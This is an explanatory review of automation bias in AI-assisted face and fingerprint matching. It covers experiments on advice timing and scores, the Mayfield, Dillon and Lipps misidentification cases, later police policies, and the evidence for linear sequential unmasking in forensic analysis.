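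The group that saw only verdicts was also more inclined to answer "match" than the group that saw scores, even when judging a pair for the first time without help. Since 90% of the verdicts were "match", people may have learned to expect that answer. However, a third group, which had never heard of the system, did not differ significantly from the verdict group, but was less cautious than the group that saw scores. The evidence that scores increased caution is therefore clearer than the evidence that verdicts reduced it.

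This is consistent with Stewart and Kukucka's finding that scores can mislead, because their scores were random, while those in the London study reflected the algorithm's measure of how similar the faces were. Such a score can help a reader notice a borderline case if the reader knows the threshold.

### When the advice appears

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested whether the timing of AI advice could reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. They ran three experiments in Germany, with 80, 77 and 86 participants, using an AI system that judged 92.5% of the face pairs correctly. In each experiment, one condition showed the advice and the faces together, and the other used a different arrangement.

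In the first, participants could ask for the verdict, and they did for 27% of pairs. They followed advice they had asked for more readily than advice that simply appeared. This helped when the advice was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than on pairs where they had not asked. Overall accuracy did not change.

In the second experiment, the verdict always appeared, and participants could also ask for a similarity score. They asked for it on 13% of pairs, and on those pairs they were less likely to follow the verdict, even when it was correct. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a score when they already doubted the verdict. Because participants chose when to ask, the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the information from their reasons for asking.

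In the third experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They changed their answer in 44% of these disagreements. The published percentages imply that they switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. It was not significantly higher than when the advice appeared at the same time as the faces.

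This arrangement cannot catch an error that the person and the AI share. If both wrongly see a match, they don't disagree, so nobody looks again. As a result, participants agreed with a wrong AI verdict on 2.8% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when they saw the advice from the start. They accepted a smaller share of the wrong advice they saw, but on some pairs they had already made the same mistake as the AI.

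### Confident wording and polished explanations

Pearson and colleagues argue that people judge a speaker's certainty partly from pauses, stumbles and rephrasing. A language model's output usually lacks these signs, so readers may mistake smooth text for confident text. Their experiment did not test this, because its guidance came on short, standardised cards.

An explanation lets the reader check the reasoning, but it doesn't always lead to better decisions. Kokje and colleagues' review of earlier research found that explanations improved people's decisions in some studies, made no difference in others, and made people more likely to accept wrong advice in a third group. People may accept wrong advice more often because having an explanation increases their trust, whether or not they check it. That would fit the earlier finding that people who had read language models' explanations often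 gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers.

But readers do not always accept a confident answer from an AI. Carragher and Hancock's participants often rejected correct verdicts from a system they knew was almost always right. In the third German experiment, people whose first answer was wrong kept it about 41% of the time after seeing the AI's correct answer.

Both tendencies may hold if the effect of advice depends on what the reader already thinks. People who asked for a verdict, probably because they were unsure, tended to accept it. People who had already given an answer were harder to persuade. A detective who suspects Cole, the former employee in the burglary example, might therefore accept a confident "match" without checking it and look for faults in an equally confident "no match". A confident accusation could also be harder to accept than a confident reassurance, because someone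 who accepts an AI's accusation may have to act against another person.

These explanations are tentative. The face-matching experiments varied verdicts, scores and timing, but not the tone of a written answer. Their participants also had no suspect in mind and no real person to accuse.

### Whether training, expertise or warnings protect readers

Many people who use face searches have little training. In their review, Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. More training might not help much, since Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits for face matching as small and inconsistent.

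Professional experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people, though individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct. In another test, an algorithm searched a database of millions of images and returned eight candidates at a time. Students made errors on more than half of the lists, and so did passport reviewers who used such software every day. Specialist facial examiners and people with exceptional natural ability do better, so who does the matching may matter more than how long they have done the job.

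Accuracy and resistance to bias are also different skills. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* gives a more encouraging result about deciding whether a crime-scene print is good enough to use. Examiners were more likely to reject a print if they knew that a colleague had rejected it, but such effects were weaker, though still present, among examiners with a professional certificate. Certification may not explain all of this difference, because more careful examiners may be more likely to obtain a certificate.

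Simple warnings seem to offer limited protection. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which an AI's judgements influenced people who had been told to ignore them. The fingerprint experts in the Madrid experiment received similar instructions, and four of the five still changed their verdicts.

Telling users a system's accuracy has had mixed effects. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people did about equally well whether they were told the exact accuracy or only that the system was right on "most" trials. In an earlier experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people followed the same AI more when they believed it was highly accurate and less when they believed it was not. A stated figure can therefore change how much people rely on a system, but they can't use it to identify which answers are wrong.

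Feedback might teach readers, but it can also make them less watchful. In Fysh and Bindemann's work, people who were told after each decision whether they were right came to rely more on the AI after it had repeatedly given correct advice. Such reliance is reasonable on average, but it makes a rare error harder to catch. An investigator who uses a face search may not get this feedback, since nobody may ever establish whether the person on the list was the culprit.

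## Misidentifications traced step by step

A few misidentifications that began with a face or fingerprint search have become public in enough detail to trace. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after a face search, and police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in 2025 over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Five details matter in each case: what the software returned, how people described the result, what they knew when they judged it, what evidence pointed the other way, and what exposed the mistake.

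The three accounts differ in reliability. Government investigators interviewed about 70 people and read thousands of pages of records about the Mayfield case. Most of the detail about Dillon comes from his own lawsuit. The account of the Lipps case combines allegations, police admissions and claims that the city of Fargo disputes.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and circulated them through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the official account of what followed. The FBI searched its database for one of the prints, and the software returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared the candidates and concluded that the print came from Mayfield,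 a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, a unit chief agreed, and the FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance.

The true source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database, so every candidate was wrong, but Mayfield's print was unusually close. Examiners compare the points where ridges end or split, and ten such points in the Madrid print were arranged in much the same way in both men's prints. Anecdotal reports suggest that such a resemblance is extremely rare, but searching millions of prints makes finding one more likely.

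The Inspector General found that bias from Mayfield's known prints was also a significant cause. The examiners reasoned "backward" from features visible in those prints. After finding as many as ten points of real similarity, they began to "find" further features in the Madrid print that were not there, reading murky details as points of agreement because Mayfield's print suggested them. They believed they had at least 15 matching points, so a rule requiring 12, which many advocates of a fixed minimum favour, would not have stopped them. The examiners were in effect counting the original resemblance twice, because the extra points came from Mayfield's print.

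The FBI examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and the edges of ridges. None of these details matched Daoud's prints, and some were visible on only one of the FBI's several copies of Mayfield's prints.

FBI rules required complete certainty, and a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print differed from Mayfield's. The examiners explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides. They had plausible explanations for the other differences too, but the Inspector General concluded that the match needed too many of them. If a match depends on five independent explanations that are each 80% likely, for example, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

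Mayfield was Muslim, had married an Egyptian immigrant and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The Inspector General found that the examiners did not know his religion when they made the match, and that their records did not show his marriage or his work for other Muslims. The FBI's Portland office learned of his religion only after the laboratory had verified the match.

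By the time Spanish police disputed the match in April, however, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion, his client and his contacts with suspected terrorists. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical, and caught the error, if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory failed to catch the error primarily because the prints were so similar and because it was overconfident in its examiners. The Inspector General also found that Mayfield's religion was not the sole or primary cause, but that it probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, along with his work for a convicted terrorist and other facts from the investigation.

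The original error therefore differs from those in most experiments on contextual bias, where a story about the case misleads the examiner. Here the misleading information was Mayfield's fingerprint, which the examiners needed for the comparison. Withholding the facts of his life from them could not have prevented the match, though it might have helped the laboratory correct the error.

The laboratory had its best chance to reconsider the match on 13 April, when the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared the prints and reached a "negativo" result. Two days later the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The laboratory also did not give the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. On 21 April an FBI examiner went to Madrid to explain the match, and the Spanish laboratory agreed to look again.

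In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield might flee or destroy evidence, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone whose testimony it may need. Apart from the fingerprint, the investigation had found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks. On 19 May a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI's match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew the match on 24 May. According to the Inspector General, the FBI also apologised to Mayfield and his family.

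The error came to light because a second laboratory kept working on the print, while every American check had confirmed the match. The FBI's second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and some members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought this had tainted the verification. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence for that, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake and was not under pressure to agree with a colleague. But the court had appointed him to review the FBI's match, so he too knew the earlier answer. His agreement makes loyalty to colleagues a less likely cause, but it does not rule out that knowing the earlier answer influenced the examiners. The second examiner declined an interview, and FBI procedure had not required him to record his reasoning, so we may never know whether his colleague's conclusion influenced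 him.

Panel members also blamed overconfidence in the search software and the pressure of a high-profile case. Neither explanation persuaded the Inspector General. The first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the investigation without declaring a match, and the FBI had failed to identify most of the prints Spain sent. However, the FBI's criteria for reporting an "inconclusive" result could implicitly pressure examiners to declare a match in a difficult comparison when the crime was especially serious.

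### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Dillon sued in June 2026 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The fullest account of his case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which presents his side. It quotes police notes and the application for an arrest warrant, but it makes many other claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

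In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage from a computer screen with his phone. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon believes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran its face search on these photographs rather than on a proper copy of the video.

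The software included Dillon in a list of possible matches. The investigating officer wrote in his notes that a sergeant told him the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not disclose how many candidates the search had returned, how they had scored or how poor the image was, and there is no sign that the officer asked. An officer who receives one name and one percentage could easily mistake the score for the probability that the match is right.

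The officer called Dillon the same day. As Dillon remembers it, the officer said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He lived more than 300 miles away, in Fort Myers. He alleges that the officer left the call out of the case file.

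In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time and then all together. She had been working that night but was busy, and more than two months had passed since. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice was weak support for the match because the face search had put Dillon in the lineup. She had also told police that the culprit was a regular customer, which was hard to reconcile with choosing a man who lived 300 miles away. Dillon alleges that the warrant application included her choice but left out the remark and the distance.

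The officer also requested licence-plate reader data for Dillon's two vehicles. The readers had not recorded either one in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. A sighting would have strengthened the case against Dillon, so the lack of one should have weakened the case at least slightly. It did not give him an alibi, because he could have travelled in another car or along roads without readers. According to the complaint, the warrant application did not mention the plate-reader search.

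Other evidence might have identified the real culprit. He did not order at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers think he ordered online or through an app linked to a phone number, email address or payment method. They believe police never asked McDonald's for the order records, or for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits.

The officer requested a warrant on 31 July 2024, after six months with no entries in the case file. In the request, the officer repeated the "93% match" and described the man the manager chose as "the same subject identified" through facial recognition. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August. Police arrested Dillon that month and held him overnight. He faced months of prosecution before the prosecutor dropped the charges, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) does not explain why they were dropped.

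### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In the Lipps case, the police searched for a match to the wrong picture. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her allegations. A woman had used a fake ID in frauds at several banks around Fargo. An investigator in West Fargo, a separate city with its own police department, ran the ID photo through face recognition software, which returned a picture from Lipps's social media.

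Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that West Fargo police described the grandmother as a potential suspect with similar features. A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with her driving licence and social media photographs. According to a WDAY News story reposted online by the user rainwall, the detective cited her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour in the charging document.

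The police chief, David Zibolski, later admitted that Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also run a search on the surveillance photographs. He pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that a person who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person pictured on it. The software may even have been right, if the fraudster had copied a photograph of Lipps, but nobody has established this. The detective's comparison was therefore the only known link between Lipps's face and the woman in the bank, and he made it after learning whom the software had suggested.

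Lipps lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. In her lawsuit, she alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage. Police in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she stayed in custody until 24 December, just over five months. The misidentification may not account for all of that time, because a Tennessee jail held her while the authorities dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. She reached the jail in Fargo on 30 October and could not pay a $100,000 bond.

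According to a police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), her lawyer told Fargo police on 12 December that he had evidence of an alibi. Detectives interviewed her a week later. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and on 23 December the prosecutor, judge and detective agreed to dismiss the charges without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring them again.

Police say they did not know until 5 December that Lipps was in the local jail. WDAY Radio's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* reports that six Fargo detectives had received an email about her arrest in July. Both accounts could be true if the detectives knew of the arrest in Tennessee but not of her transfer. Even so, the email suggests they could have asked about an alibi much sooner.

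The department at first defended its work. In WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, from mid-March 2026, the chief said that the case did not rest solely on face recognition and that investigators had taken other steps, which he did not describe. On 24 March he changed his position, saying of the department's errors, "We've made a few in this case for sure," according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He acknowledged overlooked steps but had found no sign of malicious or intentional misconduct. He apologised for the effect on public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

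At the same press conference, the chief said that West Fargo's system had "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then corrected himself: "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect" (WDAY Radio, *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*). If the chief could confuse the two while explaining this mistake, a busy detective could too.

Two other facts count against the original conclusion. West Fargo police, who had produced the lead, told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case. KEYT reported that when Fargo finally sent its surveillance photographs to the state intelligence centre, the centre suggested other potential suspects.

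*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps filed a federal lawsuit against the city and the detective in September 2026, seeking $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city denies all her allegations and wants the court to dismiss the case permanently. The chief's admissions still stand despite this denial, because a police department can make mistakes without being legally liable for them.

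### How many such arrests are known

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. Dillon and Lipps are on the list, but Mayfield is not, because his case involved a fingerprint. In March the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine. Most of the cases on the ACLU's list were already public by then, so the higher count does not mean that six more arrests took place in three months.

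The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to emerge. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026, according to the ACLU. Some possible errors also remain unresolved. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a face search in 2015. He maintained that the match was false, but he could not obtain enough information before trial to challenge it. He does not appear to be among the 15.

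The count cannot be turned into an error rate without knowing how many arrests followed a face search, and how many of those were mistaken, in the same places and years. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the technology, but not how many of the people arrested were innocent. The one New York case on the ACLU's list dates from 2025, so it cannot be compared with that total. The count also does not show whether face recognition causes more or fewer wrongful arrests than the methods it replaces, such as relying on a witness's memory alone.

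The known cases help show how mistakes get past the police. More than half involved a lineup in which a witness chose the innocent person the software had found. In several, police also had evidence against the match that did not depend on comparing faces. When Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, she was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. But these cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often the same steps lead police to the right person.

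### Rules police adopted afterwards

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after a false face recognition match and a photo lineup, and held him for about 30 hours. His case led the city to adopt some of the most specific rules on face searches. When it settled his lawsuit in June 2024, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a lineup. It also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. Indiana now has a similar ban on arrests that rest only on a search and a lineup. Such a rule would apparently have blocked Dillon's arrest, if the complaint describes the evidence accurately.

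Fargo issued a temporary directive on 20 March 2026. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), the directive restricted searches to the criminal investigation division, required every search to be tracked and to have a commander's approval, and barred detectives from using other police departments' systems. A permanent policy followed five days later. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats every result as an investigative lead and forbids officers to use one as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest warrant. Officers should submit all the images from an incident and must record how many leads the search produced. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports it.

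These rules address the known errors in the Lipps case. The ban on other departments' systems would have excluded West Fargo's lead, and submitting every image would have put the surveillance photographs into the search. But the policy lists reviewing social media accounts as one way to support an identification, along with interviews, phone data and bank records. A detective might believe that comparing a suspect's social media photographs with the footage meets the requirement, although this only repeats the software's comparison by eye. The policy has no rule about photo lineups and does not require officers to report evidence against a match. It does require training on cognitive and automation bias, but experiments suggest that warnings alone offer limited protection.

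If Dillon's account is right, a general rule that results are only leads has already failed at least once. Jacksonville Beach police had such a rule from April 2022, more than two years before his arrest. According to the ACLU, results were "strictly investigative leads" under the rule and officers had to determine identity themselves, but it did not specify what evidence they needed or how to judge the quality of an image. An officer who compared the two faces and felt convinced could believe he had followed the rule.

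At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have gone further and banned police use of face recognition, according to the ACLU. A ban prevents this kind of error, but police also lose the genuine leads the technology provides.

In response to the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory introduced minimum documentation for identifications and began developing more objective criteria for a match. To prevent backward reasoning, the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's. He also recommended that the laboratory adopt blind verification.

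### Where the errors began

| Case | What the software returned | What people concluded | What ended the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield | 20 candidate prints, none from the true source | The print was certainly his | Spanish police matched the print to Daoud |
| Dillon | A candidate list that included him | He was a "93% match" and therefore the culprit | The prosecutor dropped the charges |
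| Lipps | Her photograph, in a search for the face on a fake ID | She was the woman in the bank | Bank records placed her in Tennessee |

In the Mayfield and Dillon cases, the software gave police an innocent person who resembled the culprit. It did not malfunction in Mayfield's case, because Daoud's prints were not in the database. It may not have malfunctioned in Dillon's case either, but it is not known whether the real culprit was in that database. In Lipps's case, the software may have made no error.

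If the allegations about Dillon are accurate, people made the decisive errors in all three cases. They treated a candidate as an identification, then discounted evidence that should have made them less certain. The "93% match" shows how the two sources of error can combine. Software produced the number, but a person passed it on as a finding about Dillon, apparently without the information needed to interpret it.

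The technology still contributed to the harm. Mayfield had no known connection to Madrid, and Dillon and Lipps say they had never visited the places where the crimes occurred, so probably none of them would have become suspects without a database search. The people who build and buy these systems also decide how large the database is, whether weak matches appear, and whether a score looks like a probability.

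Better software would help in only some of these cases. A more accurate face search, or one that rejected poor images, might never have returned Dillon's name, but it would not have helped Lipps, because the police searched for the wrong photograph.

In each case, investigators could have found the strongest reasons for doubt without comparing the images again. The FBI could have asked the Spanish laboratory why it disagreed. The officer in Jacksonville Beach could have asked how a man from Fort Myers came to be a regular customer. Before asking for a warrant, Fargo detectives could have checked where Lipps was on the days of the frauds.

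## Linear sequential unmasking and the evidence for it

*Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory focused more on a "linear approach" after the Mayfield case, at least partly because of the Inspector General's findings about backward, or circular, reasoning. An examiner who works linearly finishes analysing the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU), which grew out of a proposal for DNA analysis, turns this order into a set of rules.

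### Sequential unmasking for DNA

A DNA analyst who knows the suspect's profile may treat a faint peak on the chart as real because the suspect has that variant, or as noise because he doesn't. To prevent this, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed hiding the known profiles and revealing them in stages:

1. The analyst reads the crime-scene sample alone and records which variants it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely it is that the test missed some of their variants. The analyst also writes down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
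2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the written criteria for everyone else.
3. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would meet those criteria.
4. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks whether any of them fit.

The calculation comes before the last step so that the suspect's profile cannot influence it. Suppose the written criteria would include one person in 10,000 and require a variant that the suspect lacks. The analyst might be tempted to decide that the test missed that variant. But this would loosen the criteria, so more people would meet them, and the record would show that the analyst made the change after seeing the suspect's profile.

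Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect whenever a database search produces the first lead.

### Limits on changing the record

The 2008 proposal let analysts revise their first reading as often as they liked, provided they documented each change. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) argued that this was too permissive because a documented change may still result from bias. It proposed LSU, which adds a confidence rating and limits on revision.

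A fingerprint examiner using LSU first marks the features of the crime-scene print and notes how certain they are of each one, for example using green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, compares the two and records any change to the original markings. The laboratory decides in advance which changes to allow. It could cap their number, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements fairly easily, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a colleague to review them blind first.

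Of these options, the rule that allows only additions looks weakest against errors like the one in the Mayfield case, where examiners added features that were not there. A limit based on confidence would at least have flagged late additions in areas the examiner had first marked as unclear.

The ratings can also show early on that a print has many doubtful features. Several examiners could then assess it independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a wrong identification had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the known print.

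### Why the order blocks circular reasoning

Suppose an examiner marks ten features in a smudged print before seeing the suspect's. If only six of them match the suspect's print, the four that don't are already on record, and the examiner has to explain them.

An examiner who starts from the suspect's print and looks for its features in the smudge may "find" one in a murky area only because the suspect has one there, and would have found a different feature if the suspect had been someone else. A feature that would have appeared to match any suspect has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence against this one.

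Working from the unknown item to the known one cannot correct for a genuine resemblance. Ten points in the Madrid print were arranged much like ten points in Mayfield's. LSU might have kept the examiners from finding more similarities, but they would still have had a striking one to explain.

### Extending the method to other decisions

A pathologist examining a body usually has no suspect's sample to hide, so in 2021 Dror and Kukucka published LSU-E, an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking meant for any expert decision. They also wanted it to reduce inconsistency between experts, which occurs even without biasing information.

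LSU-E sorts information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly the information might push the expert towards a conclusion. Objectivity is how much different experts would agree on what it means. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and should never receive irrelevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before learning anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* advises detectives to watch video recordings before they read what eyewitnesses said.

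### The worksheet applied to the Madrid print

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned LSU-E into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harm. The worksheet scores subjectivity and irrelevance rather than objectivity and relevance, so a low number always means the examiner can safely see the information early.

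They use the Mayfield case as their worked example. The table combines their suggested ratings for each kind of information with their recommended handling.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and record it first |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal it once that record is complete |
| Ranking and scores from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Hide them until the examiner has compared the candidates |
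| First examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the second examiner |
| Suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it from all examiners |

The ratings vary with the case. A pristine crime-scene print might score 1 or 2 for subjectivity, and a very poor one 5.

The search results need the most complicated handling. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates before passing them to the examiner. The examiner compares them, records a conclusion and only then sees the original ranking and scores. If these change the examiner's mind, the examiner must document and justify the change.

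Four of the five items have the same biasing power, including the suspect's print, which the examiner needs for the comparison. A laboratory therefore cannot simply ban everything above a certain level of biasing power. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set cut-offs but acknowledge that universal ones would be hard to establish. They based the ratings on published studies, but the ratings are still judgements, and the article does not include a trial of the worksheet.

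CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary by the US research centre that funded the work, recommends applying LSU-E before information reaches the examiner, but says it is still effective at any later point. There is reason to doubt that it works as well later, because an examiner who rates a confession as irrelevant has already read it. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, cite a meta-analysis of studies with 8,474 participants in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even though they had been told to ignore it.

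### Case managers, blind verification and fillers

Someone other than the examiner therefore needs to do the filtering. CSAFE's *A Study on Improving Forensic Decision Making* describes a case manager model, in which a manager knows the whole case and gives the examiner only what each analysis requires. The manager can still use the case facts to decide what to test and how. Krane and colleagues warn that managers may accidentally leak information and suggest a formal barrier between managers and analysts.

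Blind verification keeps the first examiner's conclusion from influencing the second examiner. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes an examiner who declared a false match in a proficiency test and noted that a colleague, who knew his answer, had agreed "without any further discussion". It also reports a European study of real firearms cases, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study is good evidence that knowing a colleague's answer encourages agreement, but it does not show which examiner was right, because the truth in real cases is usually unknown.

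Fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent, address the expectation that the suspect will match. Krane and colleagues cite a study of four crime laboratories in which, on average, more than 90% of results connected a suspect with the crime scene or the victim. Examiners who know this may expect a match even if they know nothing about the case, and LSU does not remove that expectation. If the laboratory places the suspect's print among several fillers, the examiner cannot tell which print is the suspect's.

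Fillers can also reveal mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. With five fillers, an examiner who picked a wrong print at random would choose a filler five times out of six, and the laboratory would know at once that it was an error. This works less well if the police found the suspect through a database search, because his print would then probably resemble the crime-scene print more than the fillers do. Examiners who made a mistake would tend to pick his print, as happened with the lookalikes in the photo lineup experiment. The fillers must therefore be about as similar to the crime-scene print as the suspect's is.

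Krane and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Miller of 12 handwriting examiners, all of whom had completed training and four of whom had qualified as court experts. Six of them received three forged cheques, handwriting from one suspect and potentially biasing information about the case. Four of the six wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one was undecided and one correctly excluded him. The other six received handwriting from three people and no biasing information, and all of them correctly excluded all three. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second group had both extra samples and no case information, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

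Later experiments tested fillers with fingerprints. According to *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020), fillers neutralised the effect of case information on novices. Using them only for verification also looked effective and would take less work. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020) tested 43 experienced examiners. With fillers, they made fewer correct identifications and more often answered "inconclusive". Errors were rare in any case. This added caution reduces false certainty only if the extra "inconclusive" answers are for prints that are too poor to judge.

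### Has anyone shown that LSU reduces error?

Experiments have shown that irrelevant information can change examiners' verdicts, which is a good reason to try LSU but not evidence that it works. The biologist Jeffrey Wells made this point in a reply to the 2008 proposal, writing that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA work and that if laboratories adopted the procedure, "we wouldn't know whether or not any good had been done".

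Brent Ostrum, a document examiner for the Canadian government, checked the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. Several had tested students rather than qualified examiners. In one, by Schiffer and Champod, 48 forensic science students analysed fingerprints from crime scenes, and neither case information nor access to the suspect's print affected their analysis. This counts against the main premise of LSU, that seeing the suspect's print changes how people read the crime-scene print. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite later research by Dror, Champod and others which found that it can, so the evidence is mixed.

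Krane and colleagues replied that scientists in most fields work blind whenever they rely on subjective judgement, and that sequential unmasking imposes almost no burden. "When in doubt, sequentially unmask," they concluded. This is a sensible argument for using the method, but it doesn't establish how much the method helps.

Oberlader and Verschuere ran one of the few direct tests of sequencing, though not in a laboratory science. They asked 308 people, mostly without relevant experience, to assess the risk that a fictional man convicted of rape would reoffend. Participants first answered four questions about his age and criminal record, taken from a standard risk scale. They then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. Some also read details that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy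 for the victim.

| When participants read the irrelevant details | Applied the scale correctly | Departed from its result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 48% |
| Before applying the scale | 68% | 76% |
| After applying the scale, but before the final assessment | 77% | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the result judged the man more dangerous than it indicated. Reading the irrelevant details made this much more common, and reading them later did little to reduce it. The data were about 7.5 times more probable if sequencing had no benefit than if it had one. This ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers excluded people who had applied the scale incorrectly, so the evidence against a benefit is moderate at best.

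The middle column gives weak evidence for sequencing. People who had not yet read the irrelevant details applied the scale correctly more often, and this is the step that sequencing should protect. But the difference between the two groups that read the details, 77% against 68%, could easily be chance, and the people who read everything at the start also had more text to deal with. Any benefit at this step could not have affected the final assessments, because everyone learned the correct result before making them.

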